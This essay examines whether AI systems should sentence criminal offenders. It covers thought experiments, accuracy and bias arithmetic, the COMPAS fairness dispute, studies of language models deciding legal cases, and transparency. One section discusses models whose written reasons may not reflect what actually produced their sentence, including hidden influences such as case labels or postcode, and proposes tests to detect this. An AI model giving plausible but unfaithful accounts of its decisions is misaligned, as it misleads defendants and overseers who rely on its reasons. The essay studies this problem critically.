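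The burglary case is a clearer test because nobody has to trust a claim about accuracy. Suppose the judge and the system independently choose the same sentence, 26 months, and the state then decides which one to carry out. If someone still thinks the choice matters, the reason can't be how long this burglar will serve, because that is the same either way. They may still be worried about sentences in future cases.

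Some people prefer a human judge without believing that judges are more accurate. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who says that offenders she worked with wanted a human judge even though they knew a human might make more errors. Dhami herself would prefer the algorithm. Tasioulas finds some wisdom in the offenders' preference, which he connects with being respected as a rational agent. But an offender may also hope that a judge's errors will be in his favour, a hope that the envelopes would remove. If so, he cares about the outcome, because an error-prone judge gives him a better chance of a light sentence than an accurate machine does.

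Unfamiliarity could also explain the discomfort, since people often distrust what is new and nobody has grown up with robot judges. Tasioulas reads Kahneman and his co-authors as treating the discomfort as a brute psychological tendency, and replies that it may be a sign of something valuable. His diagnosis example gives that reply some support, because diagnostic programs are fairly new too. But patients have long relied on scanners and laboratory tests, so a diagnosis made by a machine may seem less strange than a prison sentence set by one.

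Kieffaber imagines a newly founded country that uses Judge.AI from the start, which suggests a better test. People born there would have no attachment to human judges. If they never felt the lack of one, that would weaken the objection but not refute it, because people can get used to real wrongs. But if one of them could learn how other countries sentence people and come to see what her own lacked, unfamiliarity with AI sentencing would no longer explain the objection.

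Intuitions about remote cases may also be unreliable, because people fill in the details from films or from the last chatbot they used. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that a thought experiment that gives a machine the powers of an angel is no longer about AI. He imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts, word for word, what a judge would write, using only patterns in earlier texts. The monster is fantastic, but he uses it to isolate a feature he thinks real AI systems share, their reliance on correlations. Much depends on whether that is a fair description of current systems, which the thought experiment can't establish. An AI judge is a less remote prospect than in 2019, when Volokh called AI legal analysis "in its infancy", since courts in Shenzhen already use a language model to draft reasons.

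These doubts justify caution, but an intuition that survives reflection can still count as *defeasible* evidence, meaning evidence that stands unless something defeats it. For it to carry much weight, a principle must also explain why the process is wrong and give acceptable answers in other cases. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, for example, starts with a strong intuition against AI judges and defends it with the principle that a legal decision must rest on considerations that could justify it. The principle explains why replacing an economist with the syntax monster doesn't raise the same problem, since an economist's forecasts rest on correlations anyway. He thinks the monster could also replace a literary critic, because nobody needs the reasons behind a review. That is less convincing, since some readers want to know what a person made of the book.

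Juries are a harder test for Ebrahimi Afrouzi. Stern points out that the public accepts juries even though they give no reasons. She suggests that automated decisions may trouble people because they lack a human and moral framework, rather than because they lack an explanation. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls this objection powerful. He offers two replies, that juries decide questions of fact and that each juror has reasons even if nobody publishes them, but he isn't sure that either succeeds. The first would also let an AI system serve as a juror, which he thinks may not be a terrible result.

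A principle can also lead people to revise their views about familiar practices. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that his principle would condemn the automated payment orders that many jurisdictions already use, but he also warns against inventing standards for AI that nobody applies to humans. Some critics make a similar complaint about Tasioulas, saying that he compares real machines with ideal judges. He replies that a human judge could at least meet the ideal. That possibility does little for a burglar whose judge picked 26 months out of habit and found the reasons afterwards. Anyone who uses the method should therefore run it with an ordinary judge as well as a careful one.

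### What could explain a surviving objection

One possible principle is that a sentence needs reasons. The burglar is owed an explanation of why he got 26 months, and perhaps also an assurance that those reasons led to the sentence. This principle explains the objection to the lottery and allows the statute, because the judge can point to a rule. It is harder to reconcile with juries, and it would not exclude a machine that actually decided for good reasons.

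Condemnation could also explain why only the robot judge seems troubling, since a prison sentence expresses blame and a diagnosis doesn't. Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the same merciful sentence means something different when a machine passes it, because the machine can't respond to the offender with the sympathy of someone who shares the human condition. If so, the same may be true of blame. Taylor tests this idea by comparing two judges.

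The objection might instead be that the burglar should be judged by a fellow citizen, someone who lives under the same law and is answerable to it as he is. This fits Tasioulas's point about reciprocity. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, similarly argues that a jury turns the trial into a democratic act even when it reaches the same result as a judge would.

An imaginary case helps separate this last principle from the others. Suppose an intelligent alien understands burglary, sincerely blames the man and explains the 26-month sentence well, but no human court could try the alien for a crime. Someone who would accept the alien as a judge must be objecting to the AI system's reasons or to its inability to condemn, while someone who would still refuse needs an argument about standing.

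## Whether an AI system would give better sentences than judges

The assumption that the judge and the system both choose 26 months sets aside the worry that the system would get other sentences wrong. A state that wanted to replace its judges would still need to know whether the system would make fewer and smaller mistakes than they do.

### Thomsen's argument

Thomsen sets out the case for automated sentencing in five steps:

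1. A properly designed automated system will come closer to the just sentence than human judges do.
2. There is a moral reason to use the sentencing method that comes closest to the just sentence.
3. So there is a moral reason to use automated sentencing.
4. A state ought to use whichever method the balance of reasons favours.
5. The balance favours a method if there is a reason for it and all else is equal.

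He concludes that, all else equal, a state ought to use a properly designed system. Someone with a process objection can accept every step of the argument and reply that all else is not equal. For anyone who cares only about outcomes, the argument depends almost entirely on its first premise.

Critics of that premise say that every case is unique and that no program could account for everything that might matter. Thomsen replies that a case has endless features, such as the victim's favourite brand of cereal, but only a few bear on the sentence, and a theory of just sentencing identifies them. A program can consider all of those features if a person enters the facts. He adds that people are bad at weighing many factors at once, and tend to take shortcuts and justify their decisions afterwards. A program can combine any number of weighted factors, including ones whose effects depend on each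 other.

Research on bail gives him some support. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which a rule using only two factors best described how three-quarters of the participants decided. A later study of two British courts found the same pattern. But a shortcut can still lead to good decisions, and a program that relies on a person to enter the facts can still produce inconsistent sentences. If judges have to tell the program how sorry the burglar is, those who read remorse differently will enter different values, and the program will give different sentences.

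Thomsen does not want the program to learn from past sentences. Machine learning works well when developers know the right answer for many past examples. Weather records show which days were rainy, so a model can learn to predict rain. Court records show what sentence each offender received, but not what sentence would have been just. Thomsen thinks that current penal systems over-punish, often dramatically. He argues that several rival theories of punishment lead to this conclusion, including deterrence theories and important theories that cap punishment at what the offender deserves. A model trained on court records would at best repeat the same injustices a little more consistently.

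He would instead have people write the rules by hand, starting from a theory of punishment. Such a program would need no more personal data than a judge sees, and the state could publish its rules. His argument therefore doesn't support Malaysia's tool, which learned from past sentences, or language models, which learn from whatever text their developers collect.

People who write the rules by hand must also choose a theory, and experts disagree about which is correct. Thomsen suggests combining the theories according to how likely each is to be true. In his example, there is a 45 per cent chance that the true theory recommends 30 days in prison, a 30 per cent chance that it recommends 180 and a 25 per cent chance that it recommends 135. The weighted average of these sentences is about 101 days.

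Thomsen says this average assumes that every theory counts errors in proportion to their size, and he accepts that many theories instead treat over-punishment as worse than under-punishment. But the average is the best compromise if the badness of an error grows with the square of its size, not in proportion to it. If badness grows in proportion, the best compromise is 135 days, and if each day too many is also twice as bad as each day too few, it is 30. The designers would therefore have to decide how bad each kind of error is, and the sentence could more than quadruple depending on their answer.

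Thomsen's final conclusion is much less favourable to automation than his five steps are. He says that in some societies politicians win votes by appealing to uninformed demands for harsher punishment, which criminologists call *penal populism*. This has helped make the law more severe over several decades, while judges have used their discretion to soften it. Politicians who commissioned a sentencing program would probably build the same severity into it, and no judge could then reduce the sentence. He concludes that automated sentencing may be desirable in theory, but that perhaps we ought not to try it. This argument rests on a prediction about politics, so its strength depends on the country, and where judges are harsher than lawmakers want, the same reasoning favours the program.

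### Which sentencer makes the smaller errors

Thomsen's first premise assumes that someone can tell which sentences are closer to being just. Jesper Ryberg (2025), in *Punishment and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we largely lack the ethical theory needed to do this. He worries that states may soon have to decide about sentencing algorithms anyway, and will do so on arbitrary grounds.

The most convenient test is how closely a program's predictions match judges' sentences. *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (2025) accepts a prediction within 20 per cent of the actual sentence, or within a small fixed amount if that is larger. If a judge gave the burglar 26 months, any prediction from 21 to 31 months would pass. Like the New Zealand experiment with assault cases, this measures only agreement with judges. If the judge had added six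 of those months because he disliked the burglar's accent, a program that predicted 20 months would fail the test even though it had left out the judge's bias.

There is no agreed best theory of punishment, which would be the ideal standard for comparing an AI system's sentences with a judge's, and most theories give little guidance on how long sentences should be. A desert theorist can hold that robbery deserves more than burglary, and that equally serious burglaries deserve equal terms, without knowing whether a burglary deserves six months or two years. Someone who punishes to deter needs to know how much crime each extra month prevents, and the evidence rarely shows that.

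Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the missing standard. Statisticians often score estimates by *squared error*. They take the gap between each estimate and the right answer, square it, and average the results. For a set of like cases, the score has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Here, bias is the distance between the average sentence and the just one. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures noise, which is how widely the sentences scatter around their average.

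Suppose that the just term for a certain burglary is 24 months. Judges give 24 months on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so roughly two-thirds of their sentences fall between 16 and 32 months. They have no bias, and their mean squared error is 64. A program that always gives 30 months has no noise but a bias of 6 months, so its mean squared error is 36. The program is more accurate by this measure, yet it keeps every burglar in prison six months too long, a total of 500 years for 1,000 burglars.

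The ranking also depends on what the just term is:

| Just term | Judges (average 24, standard deviation 8) | Program (always 30) | Smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 100 | 144 | Judges |
| 24 months | 64 | 36 | Program |
| 30 months | 100 | 0 | Program |

The judges do better whenever the just term is below about 21.7 months, so anyone who agrees with Thomsen that courts punish much too severely has reason to prefer the judges in this example. Collecting more sentences would not settle whether the judges or the AI system do better, because researchers need to know the just term to measure bias. They can measure noise without knowing it, by giving many judges the same file.

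Vincent Chiao, a legal scholar, argues that we should compare algorithms with the courts we have, not with an unrealistic ideal. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* accepts that a small improvement is worth having, but replies that we need to know the ideal to tell whether a change is an improvement.

We could recognise at least one improvement without knowing the just term. Suppose the program gives every burglar 24 months, which is the judges' average. Whatever the just term is, the program has the same bias as the judges and none of their noise, so its error score is 64 points lower. The program still does better if over-punishment counts for more than under-punishment, provided each further month of error is at least as bad as the one before. Thomsen is therefore too quick to call training on past sentences "practically pointless". The program would still over-punish if judges do,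 but it would treat similar offenders alike.

This argument assumes that the judges' variation is noise, but some of it may reflect relevant facts about a burglar that the program's inputs leave out. The argument also fails if all sentences above a certain limit are equally unjust, however small the excess. If the limit is 20 months, giving every burglar 24 months is unjust to all of them, while the inconsistent judges would give about three in ten a sentence within the limit, assuming that their sentences follow a bell curve.

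### Comparisons of judges and algorithms

Judges are clearly inconsistent in some kinds of case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration decisions that found extreme differences between judges, even though courts assigned the cases at random. In experiments, judges were influenced by irrelevant numbers they had just seen and by knowing how events turned out. Other research suggests that judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy, for example when they are more likely to refuse a claim because they have just granted one.

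Some differences between judges' sentences reflect values rather than faulty reasoning. A lenient judge may accept more crime to avoid jailing harmless people, while a strict judge may jail more harmless people to prevent crime. Removing this variation means choosing one of these policies for everyone.

The best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm is a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues of decisions about whether to release people before trial. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, the law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so the judges and the model had the same task. The judges released defendants with an estimated risk of 75 per cent nearly as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. In simulations, using the model could have cut crime, which here mostly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people,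 or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime.

Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. To address this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges, since lenient judges release some people whom strict ones would jail. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the team had to rely on assumptions.

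They also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, including their mistakes, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges. A program that only imitates judges may therefore improve on them, perhaps because it leaves out some of their noise.

Later studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, have more mixed results. Rambachan (2024) used the same data and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing the judges' decisions where those mistakes occur improves outcomes. Replacing all their decisions might also improve outcomes, depending on how one weighs jailing people against preventing crime.

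Ben-Michael and others (2025) tested the Public Safety Assessment, a simple score based on nine factors, and found that it did worse than the judges. It more often misclassified people as likely to reoffend, and so recommended cash bail when it wasn't needed. Angelova and others (2025) found that some judges outperform an algorithm's recommendations. These judges seem to make good use of facts the algorithm lacks, such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges jailed more people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address predicted little. The study covered only 62 judges, so its findings are suggestive at best.

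The risk tools that courts use at sentencing are not especially accurate either. Researchers often measure accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1. In studies of more than 500 people, the tools' accuracy ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. All these studies, of judges and tools alike, test predictions, which are only part of sentencing.

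### Language models given legal decisions

Researchers can now have a language model make a whole legal decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Versions of the case file differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Changing the instructions did not make the model decide more like the judges.

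It isn't obvious which pattern is better. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes Posner and Saran's view that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because they can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. Posner and Saran also note that GPT-4o decided much as law students had, and conclude that it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better at judging than they are.

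That conclusion assumes that professional judges are the right standard, which is part of what is in dispute. Being moved by a sympathetic portrait of a war criminal could be wise mercy or a bias towards defendants with good lawyers. The result also comes from an appeal about the law, whereas at sentencing a judge can properly consider remorse and a hard childhood. A judge who ignored everything sympathetic about the burglar when sentencing him would be making a legal mistake.

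AI models have done better than judges at applying settled rules. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. In one experiment, judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no errors.

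Other tests have gone badly. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and other models the qualifying exam for a Polish appeals body. They averaged 72 per cent for factual correctness but below 40 per cent for the accuracy of their legal reasoning. One examiner complained that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models would probably get higher marks. But when another language model marked the answers, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners', so a state can't safely rely on a second model alone to check an AI judge.

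*LLMs on Trial* (2025) comes closer to sentencing because it examines the sentence lengths that models give under Chinese law. It tests whether those lengths change with labels attached to a case, and treats a statistically significant effect as a sign of bias. For the Chinese model GLM-4, one analysis found such effects for 9 of 25 labels. The threshold for significance was loose, but chance alone would produce only two or three. To put all punishments on one scale, the analysis counted life imprisonment as 400 months and an immediate death sentence as 600, so even testing for bias required a judgment about how severe different punishments are.

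Language models also tend to agree with each other. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found much more disagreement among people than among models on legal questions, even across different models and prompt wordings. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with human participants on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The models' answers broadly followed people's but were more uniform and more favourable to corporations and the government.

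Together, the two studies suggest that language models could have less noise than judges but that many models could share a bias, though neither study is about sentencing. The government is the prosecutor in a criminal case, so a bias in its favour would be serious. If many models shared that bias, one model would also be a poor check on another.

### The dispute over COMPAS

People who worry about biased sentencing algorithms often have COMPAS in mind. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) review the dispute over its fairness in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated black defendants as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The supplier of COMPAS replied that the scores satisfied *predictive parity*, meaning that a high score was right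 about equally often for both groups.

Both claims can be true at once. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each, and 50 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second will reoffend. In each group, a score flags 60 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags will reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
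| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 250 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 of 500 | 100 of 750 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 13.3% |

A flag means the same in both groups, but a person who would not have reoffended is three times as likely to be flagged if he belongs to the first. The gap follows from a general formula:

share of non-reoffenders flagged = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × c

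Here p is the group's reoffending rate, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders who are flagged. If v and c are the same for both groups but p differs, the share of non-reoffenders who are wrongly flagged must differ too, unless the score never wrongly flags anyone.

Designers can remove the gap only by giving up something else. If the score also flagged 40 per cent of non-reoffenders in the second group, it would flag 300 of them along with the 150 reoffenders it already flags, so only a third of its flags in that group would be right. A judge who assumed flags were equally reliable for both groups would then be badly misled about the second.

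Thomsen points out that this constraint applies to human predictions too. If judges flagged people with the same accuracy, they would produce the same gap. The constraint is therefore no reason to prefer judges to algorithms, but using either means choosing which kind of equality matters more. A burglar who would never have reoffended has reason to care most about the chance of being wrongly flagged.

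The arithmetic also depends on the reoffending rates being accurate, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute. The data record rearrests, so if police arrest one group more readily, the rates partly measure policing. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai know of no evidence that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and they use causal methods to argue that race itself raises COMPAS scores. They also find that models like COMPAS amplify the bias in their data. They think the models could be made fairer without becoming less accurate at predicting what matters, such as violent crime.

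If that is right, the model itself adds to the unfairness, which weakens the case for these tools more than the difference in false flags does. But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also say that reliable data on who commits crimes does not exist, which is a reason to doubt confident claims that the true rates are equal or that they differ.

A state could avoid part of this dispute by leaving predictions of risk out of sentencing. A hand-built system that based sentences on what offenders deserve would not need them. But it might still add months for a criminal record, and people whom the police watch more closely are more likely to have one.

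### The reply that judges are biased too

Defenders of AI sentencing often answer complaints about biased algorithms by pointing out that judges are biased too. This reply has some force, because an algorithm can be biased and still be an improvement. But *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Lopes, 2025) argues that it overlooks ways in which machine bias differs from human bias.

People regulate themselves when they have to give reasons. A judge inclined to give the burglar 32 months may find that he can't justify more than 26 on paper, and reduce the sentence. Lopes says that AI systems lack this check. Thomsen would reply that the reasons people give for their decisions are often inaccurate. Writing reasons probably restrains a prejudiced judge mainly when he can't think of a respectable excuse for the sentence he wants to give.

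Lopes also argues that AI can repeat an error automatically and on a large scale, in ways that are hard to see. Her example is the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted more than 900 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015 using faulty data from its Horizon accounting system. Horizon supplied evidence and did not decide cases, so people also failed by trusting it, but the example shows how one fault can lead to hundreds of injustices.

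This difference matters for appeals, because a court of appeal may not share a sentencing judge's prejudice. But a program that adds six months to every burglary sentence will add them again if it also decides the appeal.

But scale can also help. Researchers can give a program thousands of files, change only the defendant's race, and see whether the sentences change. They can't do this with a judge, who would soon recognise the file. Once developers find a fault in a program, they may be able to correct it for every future defendant, while training one judge doesn't improve the others. These advantages depend on the state letting outsiders test the program and acting on what they find.

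Lopes's last point is that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, may keep human overseers from catching the errors. This weakens the argument that keeping a judge involved as a safeguard would lead to better sentences.

Lopes gives good reasons to think that machine bias needs different safeguards, such as independent testing and an appeal to someone who doesn't use the same program. She does not show that machine bias always does more harm than judges' bias, since that depends on how large each is.

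### What an outcome objection can demand

People with an outcome objection currently have strong grounds for opposing automated sentencing. Algorithms have had their best results in predicting behaviour before trial, no one has yet shown that language models set just sentences, and there is no agreed standard for judging whether a program sentences better than judges do. Thomsen's worry about penal populism is a further reason for opposition wherever voters and politicians want harsher punishment than judges give.

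Objections about outcomes also support keeping a human involved, but only as a means to better sentences. A judge might catch errors that the program misses or, on appeal, correct errors that it can't. If a different safeguard worked better, these objections would favour that instead.

The same objection can count against judges. Suppose researchers agreed on a standard and showed that a program made fewer and smaller errors than judges for every group of offenders. A burglar who cared only about getting the right sentence would then have reason to demand the program and to complain if the state gave him a judge. He might be someone for whom the judge would have done better, but he couldn't know that in advance.

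Some people would still want a judge. In his lecture, Posner said of cases that could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so we ...". The odds are the same whoever flips the coin, so better outcomes can't be his reason for preferring a human.

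## Whether a sentence needs reasons the defendant can understand and contest

To contest a sentence effectively, a defendant needs to know how it was reached. A burglar who learns only that he must serve 26 months can say that this is too long, but he can't say where the court went wrong. Critics of AI sentencing often call this a lack of transparency, a term that covers at least four different things a state might give him.

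### Code, causes, reasons and a chance to reply

The state could give the defendant *access* to the system, including its source code, its numerical settings and the data behind it. Thomsen thinks a sentencing program should be as public as sentencing guidelines are now, unlike the secret formula behind the score in *State v. Loomis*. For Thomsen, someone understands a program if they can reliably predict its output for any input. A patient lawyer could do that with a page of written rules, but not with the billions of numbers that make up a language model.

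A *causal account* would show the burglar how the system arrived at 26 months, for example that his earlier conviction raised the number and his guilty plea lowered it. Many systems can't provide this for a single case. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) gives the example of ADELE, a pilot system for judges in Italy and Bulgaria that can predict how cases will end. It gives a general description of how it works but can't explain a particular prediction. Even a complete causal account might not help the burglar much, because it could explain why he got 26 months without giving him any reason to think he deserved them. For example, it might show that the system had added two months because of his postcode.

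A *justification* is a set of reasons meant to show that the defendant ought to serve 26 months. Suppose the written reasons are that a daytime burglary of this kind deserves 36 months, his earlier conviction adds six, and his remorse takes off three, which makes 39. His guilty plea then reduces the total by a third, to 26. Someone could write all this without knowing how the sentence was actually decided, just as a law professor can defend a judgment on grounds the judge never considered.

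*Contestation* means being able to challenge the reasons before someone who can change the sentence. Suppose the burglar's earlier conviction belongs to another man with the same name. Without the six months added for it, his sentence would be 33 months before the one-third reduction for his plea and 22 months after it, which is four months shorter. He can spot the mistake because the reasons mention the conviction, but that won't shorten his sentence unless an official has to listen and correct it.

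A defendant could successfully contest a sentence without seeing the algorithm's code, and having the code would not guarantee that anyone would hear his complaint. *Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency* (2022) notes that people often worry about opaque algorithms without saying what exactly is wrong with them. It argues that valuing judges' reasons does not commit someone to any particular view about algorithmic transparency. A person can want a justification for every sentence without caring how the sentencer works internally.

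### Why a prisoner might be owed reasons

Reasons help people find mistakes, and on some theories that is their only value. As Metikoš and van Domselaar explain, under an economic theory of procedure the state should provide explanations only if they prevent enough costly errors to justify the expense. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a wrong decision does a person a moral harm that the state can't simply weigh against savings elsewhere, although he denied that anyone has a right to the most accurate procedure possible. On both views, the burglar needs reasons because the court may have got his sentence wrong, so he would have no claim to them if a system never made mistakes.

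Another argument for giving reasons applies even when the sentence is right. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, holds that courts must treat a person as someone to inform and consult, not as a thing to decide about. Officials expect the burglar to recognise the court's authority, not just submit to the guards, so they should give him reasons he can consider and then accept or reject, which the length of the sentence alone doesn't provide.

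Tasioulas doubts that a machine could meet this demand. He asks whether a sentencing algorithm, even if engineers made it fully transparent, would provide "an explanation of the right kind", one that a defendant could understand as reasons for imprisoning him. He has machine learning in mind, because it works so differently from ordinary human reasoning.

A simple explanation can still fail this test. Suppose the system tells the burglar that men with files like his usually received sentences of about 26 months. He understands every word, but he doesn't know why any of those men should have spent that long in prison.

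A program that applies written rules could do much better. It could print the calculation that starts at 36 months, and the burglar might learn more from that than from a judge who says only that he has considered all the circumstances. A hand-built program could still become too complex to follow. Thomsen replies that the complexity would come from the theory of just sentencing, so a judge who applied the same theory would be equally hard to follow. In practice the judge would probably simplify the theory, because nobody can weigh forty interacting factors in their head, while a program could apply it in full. Thomsen answers that if we want judges to simplify for the sake of transparency, we can simplify the program too. That seems right, but the simpler program would be less accurate, and accuracy was his main reason for wanting a program.

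### The right result without a rationale

Ebrahimi Afrouzi turns the doubt about machine explanations into an argument that no data-driven system could be a proper judge. The philosopher Daniel Dennett once imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict stock prices by tracking subatomic particles. Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines one of these Martians as a judge. It uses the particles to predict what ink the court's printer would have put on the page if a human had judged the case. Like his syntax monster, which works from patterns in earlier texts, the Martian never gets a word wrong.

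Suppose the ruling is that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only describe particles, and the monster can only describe how often certain characters appear together. Their answers may be true, but neither is an attempt to show that Tom owes the money. A human judge could give the same sort of answer, such as "I ruled against you because I missed lunch." Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and leave without paying.

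Both creatures lack what he calls a rationale, meaning considerations that might justify the decision. He thinks any AI system that decides from correlations also lacks one, even when it makes the decision a good judge would have made.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi sets the standard for a rationale very low. Even a corrupt rule or a tyrant's whim would meet it, since both address what ought to happen. His argument doesn't assume that machines lack consciousness or can't understand language, and he would object just as much to a system whose correlations everyone could inspect. If he is right, giving the burglar access to the system and a full causal account of his sentence would only confirm that the sentence had no rationale.

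Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that the burglar has reason to care how the sentence was reached, even if the number is right and the written reasons are good. Judges' reasons sometimes fail to justify their decisions fully, and such a decision is acceptable partly because the court reached it by a process that decides cases on reasons and that people can defend in advance. The process also matters where several outcomes are defensible. If 24 and 28 months are both reasonable for the burglar, 26 may become the right sentence because a court weighed the reasons and chose it. This argument is persuasive about the choice between 12 months and 36, but less so about the last month or two, where a judge's reasons don't pick out a single number either.

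### When the machine writes out its reasons

The obvious reply is that a language model can produce a rationale on request. Volokh wants an AI judge to give reasons that support its decision, but deliberately avoids saying that it should explain why it reached that decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks this concedes the objection, because an unexplained ruling would still have no rationale even if a bystander wrote a good defence of it, and the same is true if the machine writes the defence.

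Courts already use models in this way. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe INACIA, a Brazilian system that sorts cases by whether they have a basis in law and then gives reasons for its classification. They also describe a pilot in Rotterdam in which a language model helps judges write criminal judgments. In Shenzhen, the model drafts reasons only after the judge has made a preliminary decision, so the draft can't have led the judge to that decision, although the judge may reconsider it when revising the draft.

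The order of the reasons and the decision matters for an automated sentence too. If a model outputs 26 months and then writes its reasons, those written reasons can't have produced the number. If it writes the reasons first, each word becomes part of the input for what follows, so the reasons may have helped produce the number, but the model might have produced the same number without them.

Developers could test this by changing the guideline in the model's instructions so that a guilty plea earns a quarter off instead of a third, which would make the burglar's sentence about 29 months. If the model now gives 29 months, the plea rule is probably affecting the sentence. If it still gives 26 and justifies that figure in another way, the stated reasons don't determine the sentence. Developers could also change a detail that the reasons never mention, such as the burglar's postcode. If the sentence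 changes and the reasons still don't mention the postcode, they have left out one of its causes. Such hidden influences are a realistic worry because labels attached to a case affected GLM-4's sentences.

The evidence on AI explanations in general is discouraging. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it shows how the system reached its output, and merely *plausible* if it is only believable. One well-known method, LIME, slightly changes the details of a case, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the pattern. Metikoš and van Domselaar report that an account that works for one case often fails for others, and that several contradictory accounts can fit the same system. Babic and Cohen call these accounts "fool's gold", and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin prefers to call them approximations rather than explanations.

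That evidence concerns explanations that engineers construct from outside the model. It doesn't settle how often the reasons a language model writes for its own answer reflect how it reached that answer, and this could differ between models. A state would have to test the version it planned to use on sentencing cases. *Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency* had already criticized the field's lack of empirical research in 2022.

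Even a model that passed every test wouldn't satisfy Ebrahimi Afrouzi. He thinks such a system only predicts what people will regard as correct, and that better training only improves the prediction. He discusses research on programs that detect hate speech. Programs trained on people's judgements of whether a post broke the rules matched human moderators better than programs trained on judgements of whether it contained hate speech, because people are more lenient when they judge rule-breaking. In his view, the more accurate programs used a better predictor but still weren't applying the rule.

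This argument may not rule out that current models apply legal rules. When critics say that human judges are only neurons firing, Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that legal reasoning happens at a higher level than brain chemistry. A defender of AI can similarly say that correlations describe how the model computes, and that at a higher level it may be applying the discount for a guilty plea. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that the statistics already are the higher level and the electricity in the circuits is the lower one. But a system can have more than two levels. If the plea rule changes and the model's sentences change to match, that is some evidence that it applies rules at a level above the statistics.

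The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because judges follow the rule, so a model that predicted judges well would follow it too. But by that standard, we also couldn't tell a judge who applies the rule from one who writes whatever the appeal court expects to read. The syntax argument is strong against the New Zealand model that gave longer prison sentences when the word "taxi" appeared. If a model's stated reasons reliably control its sentences, though, the argument depends on a disputed claim about what counts as reasoning.

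### Whether judges are any easier to see into

Thomsen thinks that defenders of human judges can't fairly object that algorithms are opaque. We can't observe how another person makes a decision and can barely observe how we make our own, and the reasons people give when required to are often inaccurate. With a hand-built program, at least, officials can check that it applied all of the chosen theory, and nothing else, in every case. Chiao's view that we should compare algorithms with existing courts supports this argument, since a busy judge may settle on 26 months first and look for reasons afterwards.

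Part of the public's complaint may rest on an illusion. Young (2022) reports on a paper in which Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues ask why people want explanations from algorithms when judges, recruiters and doctors don't have to explain every decision. They suggest that people mistakenly believe they understand how humans decide. If so, the public applies a double standard, but it may be asking too little of judges rather than too much of algorithms.

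Thomsen's reply is weaker for language models, because officials can't check them the way they could check a hand-built program. At most, his reply could show that people and language models are equally opaque.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that if judges have no real rationale for their decisions, this discredits the courts but gives no reason to use machines. He is right about machines, but a defender of AI sentencing may only want to show that the lack of a rationale is no reason to prefer judges, and that follows if both lack one. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also says that we know AI systems lack a rationale, while we can only suspect that human judges do. We do know this about the monster, because he stipulates how it works, but it is less clear that we know it about a real language model.

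A better defence of judges is that they give reasons others can contest without knowing what actually moved the judge. If a judge writes that the earlier conviction adds six months, the burglar can show that the conviction isn't his, and a later burglar with the same record can ask why he got nine months for it. An appeal court can reject the reason as legally wrong even if 26 months is within the permitted range. As Ebrahimi Afrouzi notes, higher courts send back many cases because of faulty reasoning, and appeal judges who agree about the result write separately when they disagree about the grounds.

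### What contesting a machine's sentence would take

This defence of judges may also apply to machines. Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues, who point out that litigants challenge the facts and reasons in a judgment rather than the upbringing or mood that may have caused it. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that if courts accept plausible reasons from a judge, they shouldn't demand more from an AI system.

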